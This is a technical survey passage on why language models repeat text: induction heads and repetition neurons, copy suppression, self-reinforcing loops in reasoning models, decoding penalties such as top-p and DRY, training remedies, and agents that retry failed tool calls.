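Neurons in the MLP layers also respond to repetition. Doan and colleagues looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They collected 1,000 texts in which the model had started to repeat itself, and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons with the largest increases "repetition neurons".

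They then tested how these neurons and the induction heads affect few-shot learning. In one of five tasks, the prompt labels strings like "X H X H" as "Foo" and strings with no pattern as "Bar", and the model has to label a new string. With ten examples in the prompt, switching off the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) lowered the model's accuracy on patterned strings by 53 to 77 percentage points across the tasks. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. With both switched off, the drop exceeded 90 points in three of the five tasks.

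Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons, which make the model repeat it. That order is plausible, but they inferred it from finding that switching off both does more damage than switching off either alone. This would also happen if the heads and neurons contributed separately. Showing that the heads activate the neurons would require switching off the heads and measuring whether the neurons become less active.

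The accuracy figures reflect bias as well as ability. Without the 31 heads, the model's accuracy on unpatterned strings rose by 3 to 38 percentage points. Some of the drop in accuracy on patterned strings may therefore come from a general shift towards answering "Bar".

These large effects may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning. Doan and colleagues chose their 31 heads by prefix matching alone, so the set may include function-vector heads. Several of their tasks also require the model to recognise repetition, where induction heads should matter most.

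Removing the repetition neurons in the middle layers does less harm. Switching off 250 of them lowered accuracy on patterned strings by at most 7 points with ten examples and reduced repetitive output. Translation scores changed by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Switching off 250 in the last layers led to drops of between 3.6 and 12 points.

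### Heads that lower repeated words

Copy suppression counteracts mechanisms that favour tokens from the context. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the context, a copy-suppression head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. Without any such opposing mechanisms, models would repeat themselves far more than they do.

In the invented example above, the induction head raised C's probability to 80%. If a suppression head then subtracted 2 from C's logit, C's probability would fall to 35%, and D would again be the most probable token, at 49%.

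*Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies two such heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, where the numbers give the layer and the head. L11H10 partly compensates when L10H7 is removed. Normally, L10H7 weakens the prediction first, which leaves less for L11H10 to suppress. Without L10H7, the prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength, and L11H10 suppresses it more. Ablating either head alone therefore underestimates how much suppression the model performs. *Copy Suppression* also reports weaker copy suppression in some Pythia models.

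### When copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a stage of training at which models copy a repeated name when they should not. The researchers tested models on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They checked which of the two names had the higher logit, so random guessing would be right half the time.

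Early in training, Pythia models did worse than that. The 160-million-parameter model was right on only 31.7% of prompts at step 2,000 of 143,000, before it recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Nine other training runs of a model this size, which varied the random seed, data order or starting weights, showed the same dip. The model got better at predicting text overall throughout, so the usual training curve doesn't show the problem.

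The model mistakenly gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct name, but both were unlikely. At the low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On average, they ranked about 15th and 29th among all possible tokens, so the model would seldom have written either.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of this model's 144 attention heads because they seemed to favour the wrong name. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' output at the end of the sentence with an average from sentences where no name repeats. This raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated one by 0.80. The increase was 0.29 in the model with 410 million parameters and 0.38 in the model with 1 billion. In another test, they changed only the name that these heads received from the first mention of "John". The heads then favoured the new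 name, which is good evidence that they copy the name itself.

The sentence ends in "to", and the only earlier "to" is followed by "the store", so strict induction would favour "the". The heads are probably not doing strict induction here, because they copy a name from elsewhere in the sentence, which is closer to contextual entrainment.

The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at the low point. In the smallest of the three models, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. In the two larger models, the same change brought accuracy to 89.3% and 81.0%.

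Other parts of the model also contribute to the recovery. Without this head, the fully trained models still picked the correct name on 78% to 99% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for its effect on the answer, so it may not work the same way as the suppression heads in GPT-2 Small. They found related changes in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo-1B, another open model, but traced the copying heads in detail only in Pythia. They do not know why copying develops first.

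The recovered models give a higher logit to the name that appeared once than to the name that appeared twice, because the name that appeared once fits the structure of the sentence. This is a clear exception to the idea that more mentions make a word more likely.

### From copied tokens to instructions and beliefs

Exact induction explains why a model continues a sequence it has already seen, but it explains little about whether the model will obey an instruction in that sequence. For example, the system message might contain "Answer in English" while the user has written "Answer in French" ten times. If the model itself starts to write "Answer in", induction favours "French", because that word follows ten of the eleven earlier matches. But a reply to a question about Australia's capital is more likely to open with "The capital" or "La capitale". Neither opening matches any part of the instructions,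 so some other process must determine the language.

The rule also works the same way whether a company, a user or a tool supplied the text, because the mark at each position identifies only the token before it. Real heads do more than this simple rule describes, so some could use information about the source, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

A model repeating a claim from its context is weak evidence that it believes the claim. If the context contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney", an induction head makes "Sydney" more likely after a second "The capital of Australia is". It would copy a string of random tokens in the same way, even though such a string cannot be true or false.

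Large models probably contain the circuit too. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they trained with more than one layer, and Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with their paper, reported matching heads in the public models GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. It is much less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on these heads. The largest models in these experiments have about 13 billion parameters, and most of the detailed causal work used far smaller ones.

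Larger models may also be harder to study by changing one part at a time. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared how the induction scores of individual heads changed in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, by about 0.1 at most. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, which suggests that the stronger heads compensated for the loss. If larger models compensate even more, removing a few induction heads could leave copying almost intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those heads played no part in it.

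## Loops: when a model's own output becomes the repeated text

Every token a model writes becomes part of its context for the next one. If the model writes the same sentence twice, the second copy makes a third more likely, and the output can turn into one line repeated until the software stops it. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define such a loop formally. A sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is in a loop of length *n* if there is some position *T* such that

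$$w_{t+n} = w_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

In a loop of length *n*, each token from some point on is the same as the one *n* places earlier. If "Bien", "sûr" and the full stop are one token each, "Bien sûr. Bien sûr. Bien sûr." is the start of a loop of length 3.

Every real output ends, so researchers need a practical test for looping, and the tests differ between studies. Mahaut and Franzon look for a cycle of more than one token that repeats at least twice. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appears at least 20 times. Loop rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

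### Self-reinforcement

In 2022, *Learning to Break the Loop* introduced the term "self-reinforcement" for the way each copy of a sentence makes another copy more likely. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times and tracked the average probability of its tokens from copy to copy. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time.

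With repetition, the probability of a sentence rose faster and reached a higher maximum if the sentence was probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences. The model is unlikely to have learned this behavior from repeated sentences, since consecutive sentence repeats made up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text it trained on.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in larger models in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even strings of random words reached a probability close to 1, although these had gained less in the 2022 experiments.

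They also looked for the smallest unit that reinforces itself. They kept two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in every copy. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, however large the gap. An induction head could explain the first result but not the second, where the token just before the target was different in each copy.

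A small rise in each token's probability can make a loop last much longer. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, write $Q_j$ for the probability that the model completes one more copy when *j* copies are already there. Starting from *k* copies, the chance of at least *m* more is

$$P = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Each $Q_j$ is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the copy. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model samples from its full distribution. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of one more copy is 12%, and ten more in a row are practically impossible. At 0.999 per token, the chance of one more copy is 98%, and the chance of ten more in a row is 82%.

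Models probably learn the tendency to repeat from ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted how words recur in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well, and it may then apply the pattern to whole sentences, which human writers rarely repeat. Pipis and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found a correlation between repetition in training data and repetition in a model's output.

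### Natural and induced loops

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether loops with the same text always have the same cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue them with greedy decoding. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases. In smaller tests with 1,000 sentences, the rate was 99% for a model with 70 million parameters and 83% for one with 6.9 billion. The Pythia models were not trained as assistants, and greedy decoding is especially prone to loops, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a modern chatbot loops.

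For each of these natural loops, the researchers built a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated passage. The model kept copying the passage in every case. This gave them pairs of loops, one natural and one induced, that produced the same tokens.

In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start. In induced loops, the probabilities started much lower and rose sharply at about the second cycle. After several cycles, the model was close to certain in both cases. Part of the initial gap comes from the design, because the induced prompt leaves out the text that had made the passage likely.

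The attention heads also behaved differently in the two kinds of loop. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much each head raised the score of the cycle's next token relative to the strongest alternative. Two heads contributed to both kinds of loop, most strongly once the context contained two copies. Nearly all the other heads contributed somewhat to natural loops, while in induced loops a few contributed strongly, most had little effect, and some worked against the repetition. The study did not switch any heads off to see whether the loop would stop.

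Making sampling more random also affected natural and induced loops differently. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. When the prompt already contained several copies, top-p sampling changed the text of natural loops, although much of the output was still repetitive. In induced loops, the model usually kept copying the same text, even with a high *p*.

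The two kinds of loop may therefore need different remedies. Switching off a few copying heads might end an induced loop but not a natural one, because so many heads support the natural loop. If natural loops come to depend on copying after a few cycles, as Mahaut and Franzon suggest, the best remedy could also change as a loop continues.

### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often going back to check or restart a step. Better training data had made loops less common in ordinary chat models, but Pipis and colleagues found that they were common again in reasoning models. They tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.

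All nine models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Harder problems led to more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained on. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does, so the smaller model must have learned something imperfectly.

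Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which such errors could cause loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to recognise, but an easy step leads back to earlier ground. Suppose the training text takes the right step with probability 0.7 and goes back with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the right step from four others, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, so each gets 0.14. Going back keeps its 0.3 and is now the most probable choice. Greedy decoding goes back, reaches the same choice again and makes the same decision. In general, with *n* indistinguishable steps and a probability *p* of going back, this happens when

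$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

To test this, they trained a small transformer to find its way through graphs with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, worse than the 20% it would get by picking a branch at random. It kept returning to the start instead of committing to a branch.

The other explanation doesn't require a difficult step. In a second version of the task, the training examples chose all five branches equally often, but the model learned a slight preference for some of them. These preferences changed little each time the model returned to the fork, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same branches and succeeded in only 44% of tests. Copying earlier choices can't fully explain this, because the second most probable branch, which greedy decoding never took, was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

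Self-reinforcement can make either kind of loop harder to leave. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. In this small model, then, a tiny amount of looping data was enough to produce self-reinforcement. (These are corrected results. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected graph models after Taehyun Kim told them about an error in the original training.)

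Only a few examples link the graphs to real reasoning. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated the same fact about a word puzzle endlessly. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before the loop, it made progress, which fits the first explanation.

### Digits, statements and endless corrections

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. The problems include square roots to hundreds of digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes, and the instructions require the model to write out every step. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table shows some of the results.

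| Model | Numerical loops, LoopBench | Statement loops, LoopBench | All loops, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
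| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the choice of problems matters. Decoding probably matters too. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation looped on 7% of AIME problems here, with sampling, but on 37% in the greedy test by Pipis and colleagues, who also defined a loop differently.

Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between loops and model size, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Separating statement loops from numerical loops may explain the disagreement, though two model families are too few to settle the question. In both the DeepSeek distillations and the Qwen3 family, statement loops became rarer as models grew. Numerical loops showed no such trend, and in Qwen3 they became more common.

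Statement loops tended to begin when the model could not solve a problem but kept going. It wrote more sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait", and its internal states began to cycle through the same ideas while the wording still varied. By the time the wording repeated exactly, the model was attending mostly to the very start of the text and to the last 128 tokens, which were full of copies. Duan and colleagues argue that this attention pattern keeps the loop going, but they observed the pattern without changing it, so it could also be a result of the loop.

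The early cycling gives some warning. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier to give each sentence *i* a score $x_i$ from the model's internal states, and added up the scores as follows:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. The sum grows only if scores stay above normal, and the method raises an alarm when the sum stays over a threshold for several sentences. It caught 64% to 76% of statement loops in eight models, on average about 36 to 51 sentences before exact repetition began.

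The detector also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Duan and colleagues call this rate low, but half the responses in their test sets were loops. If only 5% of responses looped, and a detector caught 75% of loops but also flagged 30% of normal responses, nearly nine out of ten alarms would be false. Stopping the model at every alarm would waste a lot of good reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also loop without repeating exact text. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a loop when a model keeps going back to a step it has already ruled out. A 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 83% of its failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems with greedy decoding and in 48% with top-p sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52% and 38%.

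*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows why counting only exact loops can be misleading. The researchers edited individual neurons, which stopped verbatim repetition but couldn't supply missing facts. In their models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, difficult factual questions then often led to endless self-correction. One response used thousands of tokens trying to settle the title of a single television episode and included the words "I am looping".

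### Copying the prompt while reasoning

A model can also fill its reasoning with text copied from the prompt. This is not strictly a loop, because the model may copy each passage only once. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this copying in seven reasoning models, using arithmetic problems whose relevant facts were scattered through long, mostly irrelevant text. They calculated the share of all short token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt.

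All seven models copied more as the prompt grew. From 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences that were copied rose from 20% to 30% in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42% to 71% in Qwen-3.5-Plus.

The researchers compared copying with accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, this time measuring copying in ten-token sequences. When less than 40% of the reasoning matched the prompt, the model answered 55% to 64% of problems correctly and used about 21,000 tokens. As copying increased, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens.

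Copying might cause the errors by using up space that the model needs for reasoning. A model might also copy whatever is there because it has failed to find the relevant facts. Or hard problems might cause both the copying and the errors. Fang and colleagues checked this last possibility by grouping problems by how many steps they required, and the link between copying and errors remained. They also found that correct responses copied more of the relevant text and less of the irrelevant text, so the total amount of copying can't fully explain the errors.

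Training models to copy differently provides better evidence. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with four reward schemes and averaged its scores on four benchmarks with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| What the training rewarded | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 |
| Correct answers and copying relevant text | 73.4 |
| Correct answers, with a penalty for copying irrelevant text | 72.0 |
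| Correct answers and copying relevant text, with the penalty | 81.3 |

The penalty alone lowered the score, which suggests that copying irrelevant text is not the main cause of errors. Both parts together raised the score, so learning which text to copy seems to help a model, and poor selection plausibly causes some wrong answers. This result does not explain DeepSeek-V3.2's sharp drop, because the training used a different model and a reward can change more than copying. At least some of the drop may come from unfinished responses, since most responses with heavy copying ran out of tokens in two of the Qwen models.

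### What temperature and penalties can do

A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely, so the model has more chances to leave a loop. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature removed most loops in open reasoning models, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. The graph experiments suggest why. When the model couldn't recognise the right branch, its walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. When it had only slight preferences among equally good branches, its walks were as short as they should be. A higher temperature works well for small errors but only partly makes up for large ones. It can also make the model choose wrong steps more often.

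Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop. With *p* set to 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one the model can choose. Chen and Wang call a position where this happens locked. If every position in the repeated passage is locked, the loop can never end. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short pieces of structured text up to 200 times in eleven open models. With *p* at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these passages were fully locked over the last ten copies. None were locked when the models sampled from all tokens.

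The order in which a program applies these settings also matters. Some programs apply top-p before temperature, so raising the temperature cannot unlock a position. In programs that apply temperature first, a low temperature makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of about 0.82 is enough to lock a position, instead of 0.9.

Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, however often the token has occurred. Subtracting 2 raises the locking point from 0.9 to 0.985, which is too little to break a loop whose tokens have all reached a probability of 0.999. A frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, so it can eventually break such a loop. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits how large this penalty can get.

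A method called DRY penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. If the copy is already *M* tokens long, and *M* is at least 2, the default penalty is

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

The penalty is about 4.3 for a five-token copy and 70 for a ten-token copy. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. These marks are so frequent in lists and data records that *M* and the penalty stay small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that continued despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without such a mark.

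Loops are also most common in structured text of this kind. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of its responses to structured ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

Chen and Wang count how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, and make the penalty grow with that count. Adding this to DRY reduced the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34. None of the remaining loops ran to the length limit, compared with 150 before.

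DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, probably because a solution often has to repeat an expression exactly. When Chen and Wang replaced DRY's penalty with their count, accuracy stayed at its normal level and only one of the 1,800 outputs reached the length limit, but the models wrote fewer new items when they had to produce a list.

### Training a model not to loop

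Training can also reduce a model's tendency to repeat itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* introduced a method called DITTO, which trains a model on sentences repeated many times over. It teaches the model to make each copy less probable than the last by a fixed factor λ, using the loss

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

where $P_n$ is a token's probability in copy *n*. With λ at 0.5, for example, the loss is lowest when the probability halves from one copy to the next. Names and set phrases can still recur, because the method targets whole sentences. DITTO reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text, but the tests used small models from before the era of chat assistants.

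Training on example conversations can make a model prone to loops. *Jais 3* (2026) reports this effect in a family of models specialised in Arabic. After a short round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one continuation over another, the average loop rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%.

Preference training can also do harm. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, used it on a version of Qwen3.8-27B that they had converted to read and write single bytes instead of normal tokens. It reduced the share of responses that repeated themselves or ran to the length limit from 11.9% to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and responses became three times as long. Training the model first on its own shortest correct solutions raised accuracy to 92.7%.

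A later round reduced bad responses to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of 252 responses, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The researchers had used short responses as the good examples, and many of those contained no reasoning. A low loop rate alone therefore doesn't show that a training fix has worked.

In pilot models, an automatic block on repeated bytes during decoding raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 48.0% to 60.6% with reasoning turned on, but lowered it from 60.6% to 53.0% with reasoning turned off. The block was active at 41% of steps, because normal English, formulas and code all repeat short sequences. Its replacement intervenes only after 1,024 consecutive steps of repetition.

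Pipis and colleagues instead changed the training examples. In their graph task with five equally good branches, they made each walk slightly less likely to take a branch it had already visited. With greedy decoding, a model trained on these examples never returned to a branch and solved every test. Such examples would be harder to build for a language model because real reasoning has no ready-made list of branches.

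## Why agents repeat actions that have just failed

In an ordinary loop, the model fills its own context with copies. In an agent, software helps it do so. A program called the harness runs each tool call that the model writes, then adds the call and its result to the context before asking for the next action. If $C_t$ is the context at step *t*, $a_t$ the call and $o_t$ the result, the next context is

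$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where ⊕ means "followed by".

Suppose an office agent needs Dana Bergmann's details and writes `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`. The call fails because the tool is named `find_contact`. The harness then adds the failed call, word for word, and an error message to the context. The model may copy the failed call from the context, even though developers expect the error message to steer it away from the mistake.

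### Separating the call from the error message

Gumaan devised a way to measure these two influences separately. Write $a^{\times}$ for the failed call, $o^{\times}$ for its error message and $L(C)$ for the log-probability that the model writes the failed call after context *C*. The corrective gain is

$$G = L(C) - L(C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\times}))$$

The gain is positive if recording the failure made the same call less likely, and negative if it made the call more likely.

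To split the gain, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $o^{\varnothing}$, such as "Call recorded". The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context with this reply, and the meaning term is the further effect of the error message:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = L(C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\varnothing})) - L(C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = L(C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\times})) - L(C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\varnothing}))$$

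The two add up to −*G*. Suppose, for example, that the `find_contacts` call has a log-probability of −20 before the attempt. This starting value is invented, but the changes are the averages for SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study.

| Context | Log-probability of the failed call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20 | 0.0000002% |
| The call and "Call recorded" | −8.33 | 0.024% |
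| The call and the error message | −6.09 | 0.23% |

The copying term is 11.67 and the meaning term is 2.24, which gives a corrective gain of −13.91. If the error message worked as developers hope, the meaning term would be negative and larger in magnitude than the copying term.

### Results in six small models

Gumaan tested all six models on the same mistakes in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failing call was a correct one with an error added, such as a misspelled tool name or a missing argument. The probabilities below compare the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones.

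| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Probability of the failed call, before and after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 to 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0% |
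| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 to 0.48 | 27% |

The averages given earlier come from these figures. Probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and greedy repeats rose from 0% to 19%. Nearly all the greedy repeats came from the SmolLM2 family.

Copying accounts for 83% of the total effect. The error message also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again. In five of the six models, the failed call was at least as likely after an error message as after a false report of success.

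The correct call also became more probable, since it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but the failed call's log-probability increased by about 13 nats more.

Gumaan repeated the test on program repair with the three smallest models, using real output from the Python interpreter. Here the error messages slightly discouraged repeats. In SmolLM2-360M, they lowered the log-probability of the faulty program by 0.67 nats, but copying raised it by 71 nats.

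Each failure makes the model more likely to repeat the call, but adds less than the one before. In SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first failure raised the log-probability of the call by about 19 nats on average. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats and a third added 0.7. The self-reinforcement of repeated sentences follows a similar pattern. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the right argument changed the result by about 0.3 nats or less.

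### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The runs differed only in how the harness responded to failure.

| Response to a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Describe the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
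| Keep the record, but block the call at the decoder | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describe the failure and block the call | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Keep the record and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Replacing the failed call with a description that names the tool and the type of error removed 76% of the rise in log-probability in the earlier test on six models. In two of the models, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit comes mainly from leaving out the call.

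The decoder block sets the probability of a failed call's last token to zero whenever the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out the corrected call, which often starts the same way. The block prevents exact repeats, but it doesn't make the model change its approach. In one run without the block, the model tried to save a converted distance with the same faulty `write_file` call five times. With the block, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Each variant counts as a new call, so the 8% overstates how well the block works.

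The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the failed call's log-probability in the two models tested. Gumaan links this to research on prohibitions that name the forbidden item, but this instruction didn't quote the call. A simpler explanation is that the failed call remains in the context, so the contribution from copying doesn't change.

In the free runs, the evidence against the instruction is weaker. The estimated change in repeats ranges from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 12, so a real benefit can't be ruled out. The instruction was also the only remedy that raised the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14, though the reason couldn't be determined from the study.

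Deleting the failed attempt from the context leaves the model no copy of it to repeat, but also restores the exact context that produced the mistake, so with greedy decoding the model writes the same call again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum of 83%, since the first of six failures cannot be a repeat.

The advice to delete failures comes from work such as *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), which models a task as *T* steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context and a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ after a failed attempt. The chance of success is then

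$$(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{or} \quad (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

Over ten steps, an error rate of 2% per step gives an 82% chance of success, while a rate of 14% gives 22%. According to Gumaan, Yang estimated about the same sevenfold difference in error rates from a software benchmark. But the formula behind these success rates treats a clean retry as a new random draw, which it isn't under greedy decoding.

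Clearing the context can improve an agent's performance when the model samples its outputs. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models at a temperature of 0.8, deleting all but the latest round whenever the history reached twelve rounds. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score over eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

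However, GPT-4o-mini's score on household tasks fell from 62.0 to 54.5, so some of the deleted history was useful. Wan and colleagues also found that attention to the model's earlier replies grows with the length of the history. They suggest this makes the model imitate itself, but shorter histories could also help for other reasons.

### When the mistake is the model's own

Gumaan's main test used mistakes that the models were unlikely to make. Greedy decoding never produced any of them before the failure, so copying had a lot of room to raise their probability. A stuck agent, however, has usually made a mistake that was probable from the start.

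Keeping a record of such mistakes can reduce repetition. In Gumaan's own free runs, the repeat rate was 31% with the failed call in the context and 80% without it. The negative corrective gain therefore doesn't show that removing the record of its failures would make an agent repeat itself less.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same benefit in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They define a loop as a repeated call that returns exactly the same result. In one run, the agent searched a grid for unvisited servers three times and got the same server each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Most of these repeated calls don't fail, but they waste steps just as failed calls do.

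The researchers took 150 points at which the agent had started to loop, changed the context, and sampled the next action again.

| Context | Share of samples that contain the call |
|---|---|
| Before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| Before it ran, with a note that proposes the call | 73.9% |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0% |
| Just after the call ran | 4.9% |
| At the later decision, with the record | 16.5% |
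| At the later decision, without the record | 53.3% |

Including the call's result made a large difference, while mentioning only the call made almost none, so the model was evidently using the result rather than just copying text. In a similar test, a one-line description worked nearly as well as the full record, with repeat rates of 17.6% and 15.3%, compared with 43.3% when the researchers deleted the record. To check that choosing only loops had not distorted the result, they also sampled 300 points without selecting for loops. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

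Both sets of findings would make sense if the record of a failed call makes an unlikely call much more likely through copying, but also gives the model a reason not to repeat a likely one. A call with a probability of 70% has little room to rise, so the second effect can outweigh the first. No study has tested this explanation by varying the initial probability of a mistake within one model.

### Larger models and longer runs

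Large agents can repeat themselves even when their full history is available. Under that condition, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of 300 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21%. When the harness replaced older steps with a summary, the rates rose to 57% and 34%. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all the extra loops involved calls that the harness had already summarised.

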